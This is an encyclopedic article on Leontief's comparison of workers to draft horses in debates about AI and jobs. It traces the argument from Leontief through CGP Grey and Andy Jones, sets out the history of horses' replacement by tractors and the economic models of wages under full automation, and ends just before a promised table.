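# Leontief's horses: the comparison between human workers and draft horses in debates about AI

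## Leontief's comparison and how later writers used it

The comparison between human workers and draft horses is an argument about how far machines can reduce the need for human labour. Tractors, cars and trucks took over pulling and carrying from horses, and farmers and hauliers stopped keeping the animals. People who draw the comparison think that computers, and now artificial intelligence (AI), could similarly replace workers by taking over mental tasks.

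The economist Wassily Leontief (1906–1999) is the best-known writer to have made the comparison. He developed input-output analysis, which uses a table of what each industry buys from the others to estimate, for example, how much extra leather, labour and machinery a 10 per cent rise in shoe production would take. He calculated such a table for the American economy in 1941 and won the Nobel Prize in economics for this work in 1973, according to Econlib's *Wassily Leontief*.

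Technological unemployment is the loss of work to machines. Economists have mostly doubted that it can last. When a machine lets a firm make the same goods with fewer people, the saving leads to lower prices or higher incomes, and people spend the extra money on other things, which other workers have to make. The lump of labour fallacy is to ignore this and assume that there is a fixed amount of work to be done, so that any work saved is a job lost for good. Porter (2016) reported in *Jobs threatened by machines* that the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers remembered the debate from his student days in the 1970s as one between "smart people", such as the economist Robert Solow, and "stupid people", who thought that technology would reduce employment. Leontief, who had taught Solow, also thought that it would.

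### The argument of 1983

Leontief gave the keynote speech at a 1983 symposium of the US National Academy of Engineering, as Mabry and Sharplin mention in *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?*, a critical essay from the mid-1980s. His chapter, "National Perspective: The Definition of Problems and Opportunities", follows the introduction in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The website Fabius Maximus has reposted the chapter.

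Leontief starts from two centuries in which the pessimists were wrong. Steam engines and later machines took over physical exertion, but people had to control them, and operating them took more thought as they became more complex. Labour therefore became more important, and as demand for it grew, competition raised real wages. Families took part of the gain as free time. In the century before the Second World War, the average American working week fell from over 70 hours to 42. Leontief described this as an increase in "voluntary technological unemployment", meaning that machines had reduced working hours and people welcomed the reduction.

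Leontief thought computers break this pattern because they take over the guiding as well. He argued that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, so the human role in production must shrink, just as tractors had "first diminished and then eliminated" the role of horses on farms. Horses had only muscle to offer, whereas people could still do the guiding when muscle lost its value, but he claimed that machines were now beginning to compete for that work too.

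Leontief rejected the usual reassurance that a worker who loses a job in one industry will find another elsewhere, perhaps after retraining. He called it as invalid as the claim that horses who lost their jobs in transport and agriculture could necessarily have gone to some other productive use. The logical point is fairly modest. Horses were at least one kind of labour for which no new occupation turned up, so displaced labour does not necessarily find new work. To show that workers will fare as horses did, Leontief also needs his premise about computers.

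Leontief's chapter allows for growth in service jobs through what he called lateral shifts, so he did not simply assume a fixed amount of work. As people grow richer they spend more of their income on services, and businesses buy in services that they used to provide for themselves. Employment figures mix this growth with the displacement of labour by electronics, so he thought they revealed little about either. He expected displacement to eventually outweigh the growth, because the shift has to slow down once services make up 60, 70 or 90 per cent of output, and because computers were replacing mental work in services even faster than in the old smokestack industries. His argument is weaker on new kinds of work. The blog Conversable Economist, discussing an essay he wrote the year before the chapter, remarks that he said very little about technology creating whole new industries whose products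 people want.

Leontief granted that lower pay had sometimes kept workers in their jobs for a time, just as smaller oat rations could have delayed the switch from horses to tractors. An employer compares the cost of two ways of getting the work done, so a cheaper horse remains competitive for longer. But tractors can improve without limit, while rations and wages can fall only so far. For people, he thought the limits were narrow and "very sensitive indeed".

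An invented example shows how briefly cutting a horse's oats would delay its replacement by a tractor. Suppose that feed is the horse's only cost, that ploughing an acre costs the same today by horse and by tractor, and that the tractor's cost falls by 5 per cent a year. Cutting the ration by a tenth would then delay the switch by about two years. To delay it by twenty, the farmer would have to cut the ration by nearly two-thirds, which would leave the horse badly underfed.

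Mabry and Sharplin disagreed with Leontief on this point, though they did not discuss the oats. They argued that human wants are unlimited, so in a free economy everyone who wants work will find it in the long run, if only because wages in other industries will fall far enough to absorb the workers displaced by machines. The argument from unlimited wants doesn't answer Leontief, because such wants create demand for output, and they create demand for labour only while labour is a worthwhile way to produce that output. People did not want less food or haulage once there were tractors and trucks, but the horses were still replaced. The argument about wages does answer him, if displaced workers can live on the wages at which they find jobs.

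Leontief wrote that an unaided market would tend to solve the problem of surplus workers as it had solved the problem of surplus horses, which it "efficiently eliminated" from agriculture. To make a serious point about politics, he joked that 20 million unemployed horses could have gone out to pasture at public expense if they had had the vote.

Leontief proposed two measures for people, to be taken together. The first was to share out the remaining work through shorter days, fewer working days in the week, longer holidays, earlier retirement and more years at school. Shorter hours would reduce workers' pay, and he thought that raising hourly wages to compensate would be self-defeating because employers would buy labour-saving machines faster. The second measure was therefore to leave wages to the market and top up incomes from outside it, as the United States already did through social security,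 unemployment insurance and Medicare, its public health insurance for the elderly. He told those who asked what ordinary people would do with the free time that idleness did not seem to have demoralised the upper classes of Victorian England.

He made an exception for creative imagination, which he called "the only faculty that seems to be irreplaceable by machines" and on which art, science and entrepreneurship all depend. He did not expect it to provide many jobs, because only a few outstanding people win general recognition for their imagination. For everyone else, it would enrich private life.

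### Earlier versions, and a puzzle about productivity

Leontief developed the comparison over several years. Horses already appear in Leontief (1979), *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, an article in the magazine *Challenge* based on his testimony to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, but they play a smaller part there. His main worry in that article was that the working week had stopped shrinking. In American manufacturing it fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, and it was still 41.8 in 1977. Machines kept saving labour, and he feared that if people no longer took the saving as leisure, some of them would become involuntarily unemployed. He thought more investment would not help much, because each new job needed more capital than the last. One of his researchers had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million to build and needed fewer than fifty men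 per shift.

Leontief does not mention oats in the article, but he makes the underlying argument that a drastic wage cut would "temporarily arrest" the spread of labour-saving machines, after which the old trend would resume. He also wrote that "human beings are not horses", since they can reason and vote. Leontief thus raised the best-known objection to the comparison himself, before the comparison was stated in full.

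In 1979 Leontief used the horses to explain why labour productivity keeps rising if machines are making labour less useful. He argued that the usual measure, total output divided by the number of workers, rises because the workers are disappearing. In an invented example, a district harvests 1,200 tonnes of grain every year, and one tractor always does the work of five horses.

| Horses | Tractors | Tonnes per horse | Tonnes per tractor |
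|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 12 | 300 |
| 60 | 12 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 0 | 24 | no figure | 50 |

The measured productivity of horses rises fivefold and that of tractors falls steadily, although neither the horses nor the tractors have changed. The marginal product, the extra output from adding one more horse or tractor, is a more useful measure. Throughout the table it is 10 tonnes for a horse and 50 for a tractor. A farmer who knows this will keep horses only while a horse costs less than a fifth as much as a tractor, however high the tonnes per horse. In reality tractors also improved, so the horses' cost-effectiveness fell while their measured productivity rose.

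In 1983 Leontief repeated the exercise with a telephone exchange where automatic switchboards gradually replace 1,500 operators. When the last operator leaves, labour productivity becomes infinite. Both examples assume that output, whether the harvest or the number of calls, stays constant. This assumption is harmless in a lesson about statistics, but an employment forecast based on it would commit the lump of labour fallacy, because people make more calls when calls become cheaper.

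Leontief developed the premise about computers most fully in *The Distribution of Work and Income*, an essay in Scientific American's September 1982 special issue on the mechanisation of work. He wrote that machines that displaced human muscle were giving way to machines that take over the functions of the human nervous system. In passages quoted by Conversable Economist, he compared technical progress to humanity's slow return to the Garden of Eden and asked what would happen if people suddenly arrived. Nobody would earn a wage, because everything would be produced without work, and "everyone would starve in Paradise" until new income policies were in place.

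Another example in Leontief's essay is an Iowa farm family. Fifty years before 1982, the family farmed with a team of horses and worked 75 or 80 hours a week, and its income was in effect a wage for those hours. By 1982 the farm was fully mechanised. The family perhaps earned no more from its labour, but it lived far better because it owned the machines and collected the return on them. Leontief wanted public policy to do for other workers what ownership had done for this family. Conversable Economist objects that the example leaves out the families who stopped farming. Agriculture employed 25 to 30 per cent of American workers at the start of that half-century and 2 or 3 per cent at the end, so roughly nine in ten farm families had left.

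Leontief brought his arguments about horses and computers together in 1983, in a short piece for the newsletter *Bottom Line Personal* dated 30 April. He wrote that tractors, cars and trucks made horses unnecessary, that a farmer could not put off the change by feeding them fewer oats, and that no political problem followed because "horses don't vote". That September an academic article, *Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income*, made the same case about computers and labour in sober terms and again recommended income policies. The results of his own modelling were less alarming than the comparison suggests. In a 1986 book, Leontief and Duchin concluded that, given certain conditions, automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000.

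### Grey's video

Three decades later, the comparison reached a much larger public. On 13 August 2014, CGP Grey, a pseudonymous maker of explanatory videos, released a fifteen-minute film on YouTube called *Humans Need Not Apply*. Elmer-DeWitt (2014) reported in *Bots already dominate the stock exchanges. Your job is next* that it had 1.5 million views within four days. Elmer-DeWitt found the film "disturbingly persuasive" and summed up its message as being that people now stand where horses stood in 1915, when the horse population peaked. Grey later retitled the film *What Happened to Horses Is Happening to Us*.

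Grey imagines two horses in the early 1900s talking about technology, one of them worried about the new "mechanical muscles". He uses the scene to challenge the belief that new jobs always turn up, and people still use it that way. In March 2021, a commenter quoted it to dispute the claim that we always discover new jobs after a technological revolution. The comment appears on a page collected by HN Theater, which tracks videos mentioned on the technology forum Hacker News.

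Grey then moves from muscles to minds. Engines pushed horses out of the economy, and Grey says "mechanical minds will do the same to humans", as quoted in Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry*. Grey adds that this won't happen at once or everywhere, but will happen on a large enough scale and soon enough to be a huge problem for a society that has not prepared. Leontief took the same step in 1983, but Grey could point to newer evidence, such as software that trades shares with other software, newspapers that already ran computer-written financial stories, and robots at work in laboratories and warehouses. *The ownership of the machines* (2014), a reply on the economics blog Digitopoly three days after the film's release, summarizes the film as two pieces of advice for anyone who feels safe: look back at the horses, and look at what robots can do now.

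Grey's film *Humans need not apply* goes further than Leontief in two ways. Leontief made an exception for creative imagination, but Grey counts creative jobs among those at risk, as AI4K12 notes in its entry for the film in a list of AI teaching materials. Grey also argues that automation is inevitable because technology improves faster than biology can and "economics always wins", whereas Leontief thought that voters could refuse the market's solution.

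Another line in *Humans Need Not Apply* is more exact about the economics than that slogan. Grey says that horses are unemployable because there is little work they can do that pays for their housing and hay, not because they turned lazy. The test is whether the value of a horse's work covers the cost of keeping it alive and fit to work, and a horse can fail it even if it can pull a plough perfectly well. Leontief's remarks about oats rest on the same test.

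When Porter retold Leontief's version in the *New York Times* in 2016, most economists still rejected the analogy, although he thought the consensus was "starting to fray". Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard had called it unlikely that millions of workers were headed for the glue factory. A more recent post on the forum LessWrong, *Learning more from horse employment history*, attributes much of the scorn for the comparison to its association with failed forecasts, and defends it as a way of thinking about AI that could do practically everything people can.

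### Jones and the question of speed

Leontief and Grey were mainly concerned with whether machines would displace people. Andy Jones, one of the first researchers hired at the AI company Anthropic, used the horses to ask how much warning there would be. In *Horses*, a five-minute talk from the summer of 2025 that he posted on 8 December that year, he says that steam engines arrived around 1700 and improved by about 20 per cent a decade for two centuries. Horses were unaffected for the first 120 years, he says, but 90 per cent of those in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. He concludes that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly.

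His second case is chess. Computers gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90 per cent. jzhao.xyz's *Step changes from steady progress*, a later note that draws on the talk, explains why steady improvement produces such a jump. A machine's results against a fixed opponent follow an S-shaped curve as its skill rises. While it is far behind, it loses nearly every game, so years of improvement barely change its results. Each gain changes many results only when the two are close to equal.

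The standard Elo formula supports this, though it implies a somewhat slower change than Jones gives. A player whose opponent is rated d points higher has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game. An expected score of 10 per cent corresponds to a deficit of about 380 points and one of 90 per cent to a lead of the same size, so the computer has to gain about 760 points to go from one to the other. At 50 points a year, that takes about fifteen years rather than ten, which is still short compared with the forty years of progress that Jones describes.

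Jones's third case is his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff were answering about 4,000 technical questions a month from new colleagues. That December, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later Jones was getting 80 per cent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at a thousandth of what he cost.

These figures bear on the lump of labour fallacy, the assumption that the amount of work is fixed, though Jones doesn't say so. The amount of work grew more than sevenfold once answers became cheap, as the economists' reply to Leontief would predict, but the machine did nearly all of the extra work and most of the old work too. However, Jones says that answering questions was only part of his work.

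He hopes people will get the two decades horses had, but expects "a lot less". Horses may have had rather longer than he allows. According to *Learning more from horse employment history*, in 1950 the number of horses in the United States was 70 per cent below its peak, and in 1960 it was 85 per cent below. This is a slower fall than the one he described in his talk.

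## How engines replaced working horses

Steam power did not reduce the demand for horses in the nineteenth century. Trains took over long journeys, but the traffic they brought created more short ones for horses. Horse numbers fell only after cars, trucks and tractors with internal combustion engines could do nearly everything horses did. On American farms, the replacement took about forty years.

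### Canals and railways

A horse towing a canal boat can move about fifty times as much as one pulling a cart. Canals made transport cheaper and so brought much more traffic, which offset at least some of the expected loss of work for horses. It is hard to say whether the canal routes themselves ended up with more horses than before.

Railways were a greater threat to working horses because locomotives didn't need them. According to *A horse-drawn society?* (2008), an essay on Victorian transport, 29 coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, the year the railway between them opened. A year later there were four, and two years after that only one. Doncaster, a staging post for coaches, had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, after five years with a railway.

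These losses came where the railway ran alongside an old coach road. Elsewhere, trains delivered people and goods to stations, and only horses could take them the rest of the way. Railways therefore also complemented horses, making their work more valuable. The historian F. M. L. Thompson, whom the essay quotes, wrote that the railways depended on carts and carriages, and estimated that feeder services and traffic within the growing towns increased horse-drawn traffic three- or fourfold.

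The number of horses in commercial passenger transport in Britain rose from 103,000 in 1851 to 464,000 in 1901, and the number pulling freight rose from 161,000 to 702,000. By 1911 there were 832,000 freight horses. Horse prices also rose. The London and South Western Railway paid £44 10s for a horse in 1867 and £54 17s for the same type in 1872, an increase of 23 per cent.

Railway companies owned many horses. In 1913 they had 27,826 for carting goods and shunting wagons, according to *The Fall of the Railway Horse* (2016), and the last railway horse retired only in 1967. Edgerton (2008) points out in *The Shock of the Old* that the huge horse-drawn city of 1900 was new, not a leftover from an age before machines. London had about 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900, according to the history website The Victorian Web.

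The same site puts the number of horses and mules in the United States at 4.3 million in 1840 and 27.5 million in 1910, so demand for horses kept growing in the railway age. The British transport figures are better evidence that railways helped demand grow, because much of the American increase came from the settlement of new farmland. In the states from Minnesota and the Dakotas down to Missouri and Kansas, the number of animals rose from 0.2 million to 7.5 million over the same period.

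### What early tractors could not do

The first petrol tractors went on sale in 1902 and weighed between 9 and 14 tonnes, according to *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012). American farmers had only about a thousand of them in 1910. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of how the tractor spread through American farming, explains that these machines could plough, harrow and drive stationary equipment by a belt. They could not weed between rows of growing crops or power a machine they were towing, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses.

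Manufacturers first made tractors smaller and cheaper. Henry Ford's mass-produced Fordson appeared in 1917, and in January 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. The Farmall, the first general-purpose tractor, followed in 1924. It sat high off the ground on small front wheels, so it could drive through a field of young maize or cotton without crushing the plants. It was also one of the first tractors with a power take-off, which carries engine power to a towed machine such as a harvester.

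Rubber tyres followed in 1932. They made tractors last longer by reducing vibration, and in some uses raised pulling efficiency by as much as half. They also let farmers use tractors for haulage and drive them between scattered fields, so horses lost another of their remaining jobs. Within six years of their introduction, 95 per cent of new tractors had rubber tyres, and by 1940 general-purpose models made up 85 per cent of tractor sales.

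A series of separate inventions enabled tractors to do practically all the work that horses did on farms. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s. Someone judging by the tractors of 1915 could reasonably have expected every farm to keep a team of horses for the lighter work.

### Why farms kept both

In 1940, 53 per cent of American farms had horses or mules but no tractor. Another 18.6 per cent had both, and only 4.5 per cent had a tractor and no animals. The remaining 24 per cent had neither, and many of these probably hired a contractor. Counting farms understates how far tractors had replaced animals, because the farms with tractors were mostly the larger ones and a tractor can pull much more than a horse. Tractors accounted for 11 per cent of the pulling capacity on farms in 1920, 40 per cent in 1930 and 65 per cent in 1940.

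To find out what drove the change, Olmstead and Rhode assembled data on 48 states for eight years between 1920 and 1959. They had to separate cause from effect, because larger farms had more reason to buy tractors, but farmers who bought tractors also took on more land to use them. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had expanded their farms, by 120 acres on average.

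Olmstead and Rhode estimated two equations together, one for tractor ownership and one for cropland per farm. They assumed that the costs of tractors and fuel, relative to wages, affect farm size only through tractor ownership, and that land costs and when a state was settled affect tractor ownership only through farm size. They found that 10 per cent more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor by about 8 per cent.

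Yet by this measure, the growth of farms explains only about 8 per cent of the tractor's spread, and the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages explains another 22 per cent, with a wide margin of error. Most of the rest is a general trend that the equations cannot break down. Better tractors are a plausible explanation, given the engineering history, but the trend would also include anything else that changed nationwide, such as farmers' knowledge of the machines.

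Falling prices also slowed the change. Breeders can't quickly reduce the number of horses already alive, so when demand fell, the price fell until someone was willing to use them. In real terms, a grown horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915. Feed also became cheaper, which lowered the cost of keeping a horse, as would the smaller oat ration Leontief imagined. Horses and mules ate the produce of about 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960, and the land they no longer needed added to the supply of other crops.

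Cheap horses delayed the adoption of tractors even where few farms had one. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had halved since 1920 because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their horses. Caterpillar tractor dealers in California shipped traded-in horses to the South to keep them off the local market.

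Earlier studies found little difference between the cost of farming with horses and with tractors, which seemed to explain why farms kept both for so long. Olmstead and Rhode think this comparison is the wrong one to make, because the price of horses kept adjusting to competition from tractors. They prefer to treat horses as a stock of capital that wears out. The important date is then when people stop paying for new horses, which may be long before they get rid of the old ones.

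They measure this with "Dobbin's q", the price of a grown horse divided by the cost of rearing one. The name comes from Tobin's q, the same ratio for capital assets in general. Suppose that rearing a horse costs $150 and a grown one sells for $75. A breeder loses money on every foal and stops breeding. A farmer who already owns a horse can get only $75 for it, so it may well be worth keeping for the rest of its life.

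Breeders behaved much as this predicts. Between 1914 and 1960, a lasting 10 per cent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts per horse by 7 to 9 per cent. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys used to breed mules) peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two-thirds ten years later. From the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of the pulling power farmers added, except in the worst of the Depression.

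### How sudden the fall was

The table gives the number of horses and mules on American farms. It includes mules because they did much of the work in the South. The figures come from two tabulations in the 1959 Census of Agriculture, *Horses and Mules* and *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*, which the US Department of Agriculture hosts.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Horses alone on farms (millions) |
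|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 | no separate count |
| 1860 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| 1880 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| 1900 | 21.5 | 18.3 |
| 1910 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| 1920 | 25.2 | 19.8 |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 13.5 |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 10.1 |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| 1959 | 2.9 | no separate count |

Published figures for the total fall differ mainly because they start from different counts. The number of horses and mules on farms fell 88 per cent, from 25.2 million to 2.9 million. Starting from the 19.8 million horses alone gives 85 per cent, but the final count still includes mules. *You are not a horse*, a newsletter on AI and the future of labour, starts from 27.3 million in 1920, which matches the farm animals plus some 2.1 million horses in towns and elsewhere, but its final figure of about 3 million covers only farms.

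By any of these counts, the decline was long and fairly even. Farms lost 6.3 million animals in the 1920s, 5.0 million in the 1930s, 6.3 million in the 1940s and 4.7 million in the 1950s. Because fewer animals remained each decade, these similar losses raised the rate of decline from about 3 per cent a year to more than 9. The number on farms fell by 60 per cent between 1930 and 1950, a period in which Jones says 90 per cent of American horses disappeared.

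The number of horses fell much faster away from farms. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 3.45 million in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and only 380,000 in 1925, a drop of more than 80 per cent in the last five years. These estimates are rougher than the farm census figures, but the cropland that fed these horses also shrank, from 14 million acres in 1915 to 2 million in 1930.

Even on farms, demand for horses fell well before their numbers did. Farms still had three-quarters as many horses in 1930 as in 1920, but the average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. The USDA warned in its yearbook for 1931 that breeders were producing only half the colts needed to maintain the stock.

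In a survey of American farms in 1956, about two-thirds of those that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days in the year (Csorba 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*). Horse labour therefore ended faster than a head count suggests. Jones's word "suddenly" suits the breeders and the city stables better than the farms.

### What happened to the animals

The number of horses fell mostly because owners let them grow old and did not replace them. Many farmers were fond of their horses and kept them after buying a tractor, which Olmstead and Rhode think must have slowed the change. In 1940, the number of horses slaughtered in federally inspected plants equalled only 6 per cent of that year's fall in the farm horse population. The share rose after the war, reaching 49 per cent in 1956. Most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

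Csorba's yearly figures for 1940 to 1958 add up to about 3.4 million animals slaughtered, while the population fell by 11.4 million. Slaughter probably accounted for less than 30 per cent of all deaths, because foals replaced some of the animals that died, so more animals died than the net fall shows. However, the figures leave out slaughter at plants without federal inspection.

In Britain the proportion seems to have been higher. Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse* quotes a 1952 report by the animal charity Blue Cross, which put the number of farm horses slaughtered since 1939 at 719,500. The charity also estimated that the country's total equine population had fallen by 1.5 million in roughly the same period.

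According to Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007), American horse numbers reached their lowest point around the end of the 1950s and have partly recovered since. The size of the recovery is uncertain. The USDA counted 3.75 million horses, ponies, mules and donkeys in 2002, but only on farms with at least $1,000 of produce a year. The American Horse Council, a lobbying organisation, put the number of horses at 9.2 million in 2003. It has a reason to prefer large numbers, but Kilby considers its figure more complete because the farm census misses many horses kept on small plots. Even 9.2 million is a third of the number of horses and mules in 1910, and nearly all of today's animals are kept for riding, sport and company.

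### The people who left the farms

Tractors also displaced farm workers. USDA estimates cited by Olmstead and Rhode show that by 1944, compared with the years around 1920, tractors were saving about 940 million hours of field work a year and another 760 million hours of caring for horses and mules. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that by 1960 the total saving had reached at least 3.4 billion hours a year, equivalent to 1.7 million full-time workers, or 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

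Steckel and White give a much larger figure, more than eight million workers, because they ask a broader question. They estimate that with the methods of 1910, American farming would have needed 14.4 million workers in 1954, including those growing feed for the horses. It actually used the equivalent of about 6 million full-time workers. They also count the labour saved by combine harvesters and mechanical pickers, which grew out of the tractor. Farms employed only about 12 million people in 1910, so some of the eight million must be people who never worked on farms but would have without tractors.

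Some people left farming for better-paid work rather than because tractors displaced them. Csorba notes that jobs outside farming sped up the merging of small farms into larger ones, which could afford machinery. Many families left gradually. By 1954 almost half of American farm operators had a paid job away from the farm, and more than a million worked at it over 200 days a year.

The tractor made both horses and farm workers surplus, but only the workers eventually found new jobs on a large scale, in manufacturing and services. Cheaper food helped to create those jobs by leaving households more to spend on other things. The adjustment was slow. Farm wages stayed well below wages elsewhere, even for people with similar education, and Steckel and White take this as a sign that too many workers were still on the land.

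## Can wages fall below the cost of living?

The argument that people could go the way of the horses has four steps:

1. A general substitute arrives, meaning a technology that can take over practically all the tasks of a worker or an animal.
2. Its cost keeps falling.
3. The marginal product of the old input, the value of what one more worker or horse adds, drops below its upkeep cost.
4. Employers stop using the old input.

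Horses went through all four. The second is well under way with AI. The cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

Most of the dispute is about the third step, which does not follow from the first two. Machine time might stay expensive, workers might become more productive along with the machines, or the cost of living might fall too. The fourth step works differently for people than for horses. Someone with savings or a pension can take a job that pays less than it costs to live, so the important question is whether people could live on their wages.

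### Comparative advantage

A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output to do the task than other producers would. David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain trade. Even a country that makes everything less efficiently than its neighbour has a comparative advantage in something, and both countries can gain if it specialises in that and trades for the rest.

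Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, call it "nonsensical" to predict that computers and robots will have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in every activity. They expect most workers to still have useful tasks in a far more automated economy. Their logic is sound, because comparative advantage compares one task with another, and no worker or machine can have it in all of them.

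An example from the forum LessWrong shows how much this is worth to a horse. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The farmer has one of each and 3 acres to plough every day, and uses any spare capacity to haul goods for money.

| What the horse does | What the tractor does | Ton-miles hauled in the day |
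|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ploughs 3 acres, then hauls | 20 |
| Hauls | Ploughs 3 acres, then hauls | 25 |
| Ploughs 1 acre | Ploughs 2 acres, then hauls | 30 |

The tractor is better at both ploughing and hauling. In the time it takes each to plough an acre, the tractor could haul 10 ton-miles and the horse only 5, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. Each acre the horse ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles, twice what the horse could have hauled instead of ploughing.

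A tractor can haul those 10 ton-miles in a fifth of a day. Suppose the farmer can hire another tractor for $4 a day. The horse is then worth at most $0.80 a day, because the farmer could get the same work done for that price without it. If the hire price falls to $2, the horse is worth at most $0.40 a day, regardless of its upkeep. A horse that costs $0.60 a day to keep can cover that cost when a tractor hires for $4 but loses money when the price is $2, even though it works as well as ever and still has its comparative advantage.

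Comparative advantage guarantees that horses have some use, but not that their wages cover the cost of keeping them. The economic historian Gregory Clark made this point in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), in a passage quoted on The Geography of Transport Systems' page *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below two million by 1924. Clark wrote that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have stayed in work, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed".

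Mokyr and colleagues grant part of this. They think some workers' wages may need topping up through redistribution, and that governments may have to provide more food, housing, education and health care. But they do not discuss horses, as the economist Brad DeLong complained in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015). DeLong pointed out that someone could have written a century earlier, in nearly the same words they had used about workers, that most horses would still have useful tasks to do.

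The ploughing example assumes that the farmer can get more tractor time at $4 a day, which limits the horse's value to $0.80. If there were only one tractor and no way to get another, the horse would be worth whatever customers would pay for 10 ton-miles of haulage. Ricardo's countries were in this position, since each had a fixed number of workers. Factories can make more tractors, and companies can run more copies of an AI model, so the outcome depends on how quickly and cheaply they can do so.

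### Barnett's model and Tabarrok's reply

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) considers what would happen if the number of AI workers grew very quickly. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work, and treats it as an addition to the labour supply.

In a simple version of his model, output is K^α L^(1−α). K is capital, such as factories and roads, L is the number of workers, human or artificial, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital matters. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour:

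wage = (1 − α)(K/L)^α

The wage therefore depends on how much capital there is per worker. If α is 1/3, a conventional value, and AI multiplies the number of workers by a thousand while capital stays the same, the wage falls tenfold, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10. Output rises a hundredfold, but the owners of the AI workers receive nearly all of the income that goes to labour. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage returns to its old level.

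Barnett thinks capital could lag behind for a while. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would require lengthy planning and permitting. However, he accepts that AI would also speed up construction and research, so wages might hold up or even rise for many years.

Over the long run Barnett is more pessimistic, because land and some other resources cannot grow with investment. The effect on wages is small at first. If landowners receive 5 per cent of output, and workers and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, the wage falls by about 30 per cent. Halving it takes millionfold growth. Better technology could easily make up for that, so Barnett's argument works only if technology eventually stops improving. He argues that it must, since growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about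 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

That is a good reason to expect a limit eventually, but it is weak evidence about this century. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. The 2045 estimate must rest mainly on the assumption that capital will lag behind AI.

Barnett also explains why wages might not recover. In an economy with only human workers, a wage below subsistence would shrink the population until labour became scarce enough for the wage to rise again. With AGI, companies could keep adding AI workers as long as their output covered the cost of their energy, which might be far less than the cost of feeding a person. In *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), he and his co-authors still expect most people to be much better off even if wages collapse, because they will have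 other income.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics on Substack, objected in a reply to Barnett that the model makes AI a perfect substitute for people, meaning that AI replaces them at the same rate in every task. In the model, if AI does the work of ten software engineers, it also has to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers.

Even people are not perfect substitutes for one another. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily employers swap one kind of worker for another, and it is infinite for perfect substitutes. Tabarrok gives a value of just under 2 for high-skilled and low-skilled workers. When substitution is imperfect, more AI raises how much an extra person can add, because that person frees AI for what it does best, as the horse freed the tractor for haulage. Tabarrok admits that wages could still fall if the goods people make become cheap enough.

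He thinks horses had no such protection, because engines were about a hundred times better at practically everything horses did. The tractor's history doesn't support this, because tractors took over horses' jobs one at a time. The tractor in the ploughing example is also an imperfect substitute, five times better at one job and ten times better at the other, and the horse still loses its place once tractors are cheap enough. Imperfect substitution can delay replacement for decades, as it did on American farms, but it didn't prevent the replacement of horses and by itself wouldn't prevent the replacement of people.

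Tabarrok's better argument is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital. A farmer, for example, earns more by driving a tractor. Over the past three centuries, workers faced growing competition from other people, who are much closer substitutes for them than AI is. Wages rose anyway because technology and capital grew faster than the workforce.

Like human workers, horses benefited for a long time from new technology, such as canals. Their position worsened when the important improvements went into machines that didn't need horses. Wages could come under similar pressure if investors prefer machines that work alone to tools that people use.

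### When full automation raises wages

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, defines full automation as AI and robots that can produce everything people consume, using inputs that cost less than people now earn for their part in the same work. Almost any economic model then implies much higher output and a much lower labour share, the fraction of output that goes to wages. Because wages depend on both, they can rise or fall.

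In one of Trammell's formulas, output equals (√(AK) + √(BL))², where K is capital, L is labour, and A and B are the technologies that make each more productive. Under this formula, machines can produce everything without people, but people still add something different. The table keeps L and B at 1 and increases the machinery.

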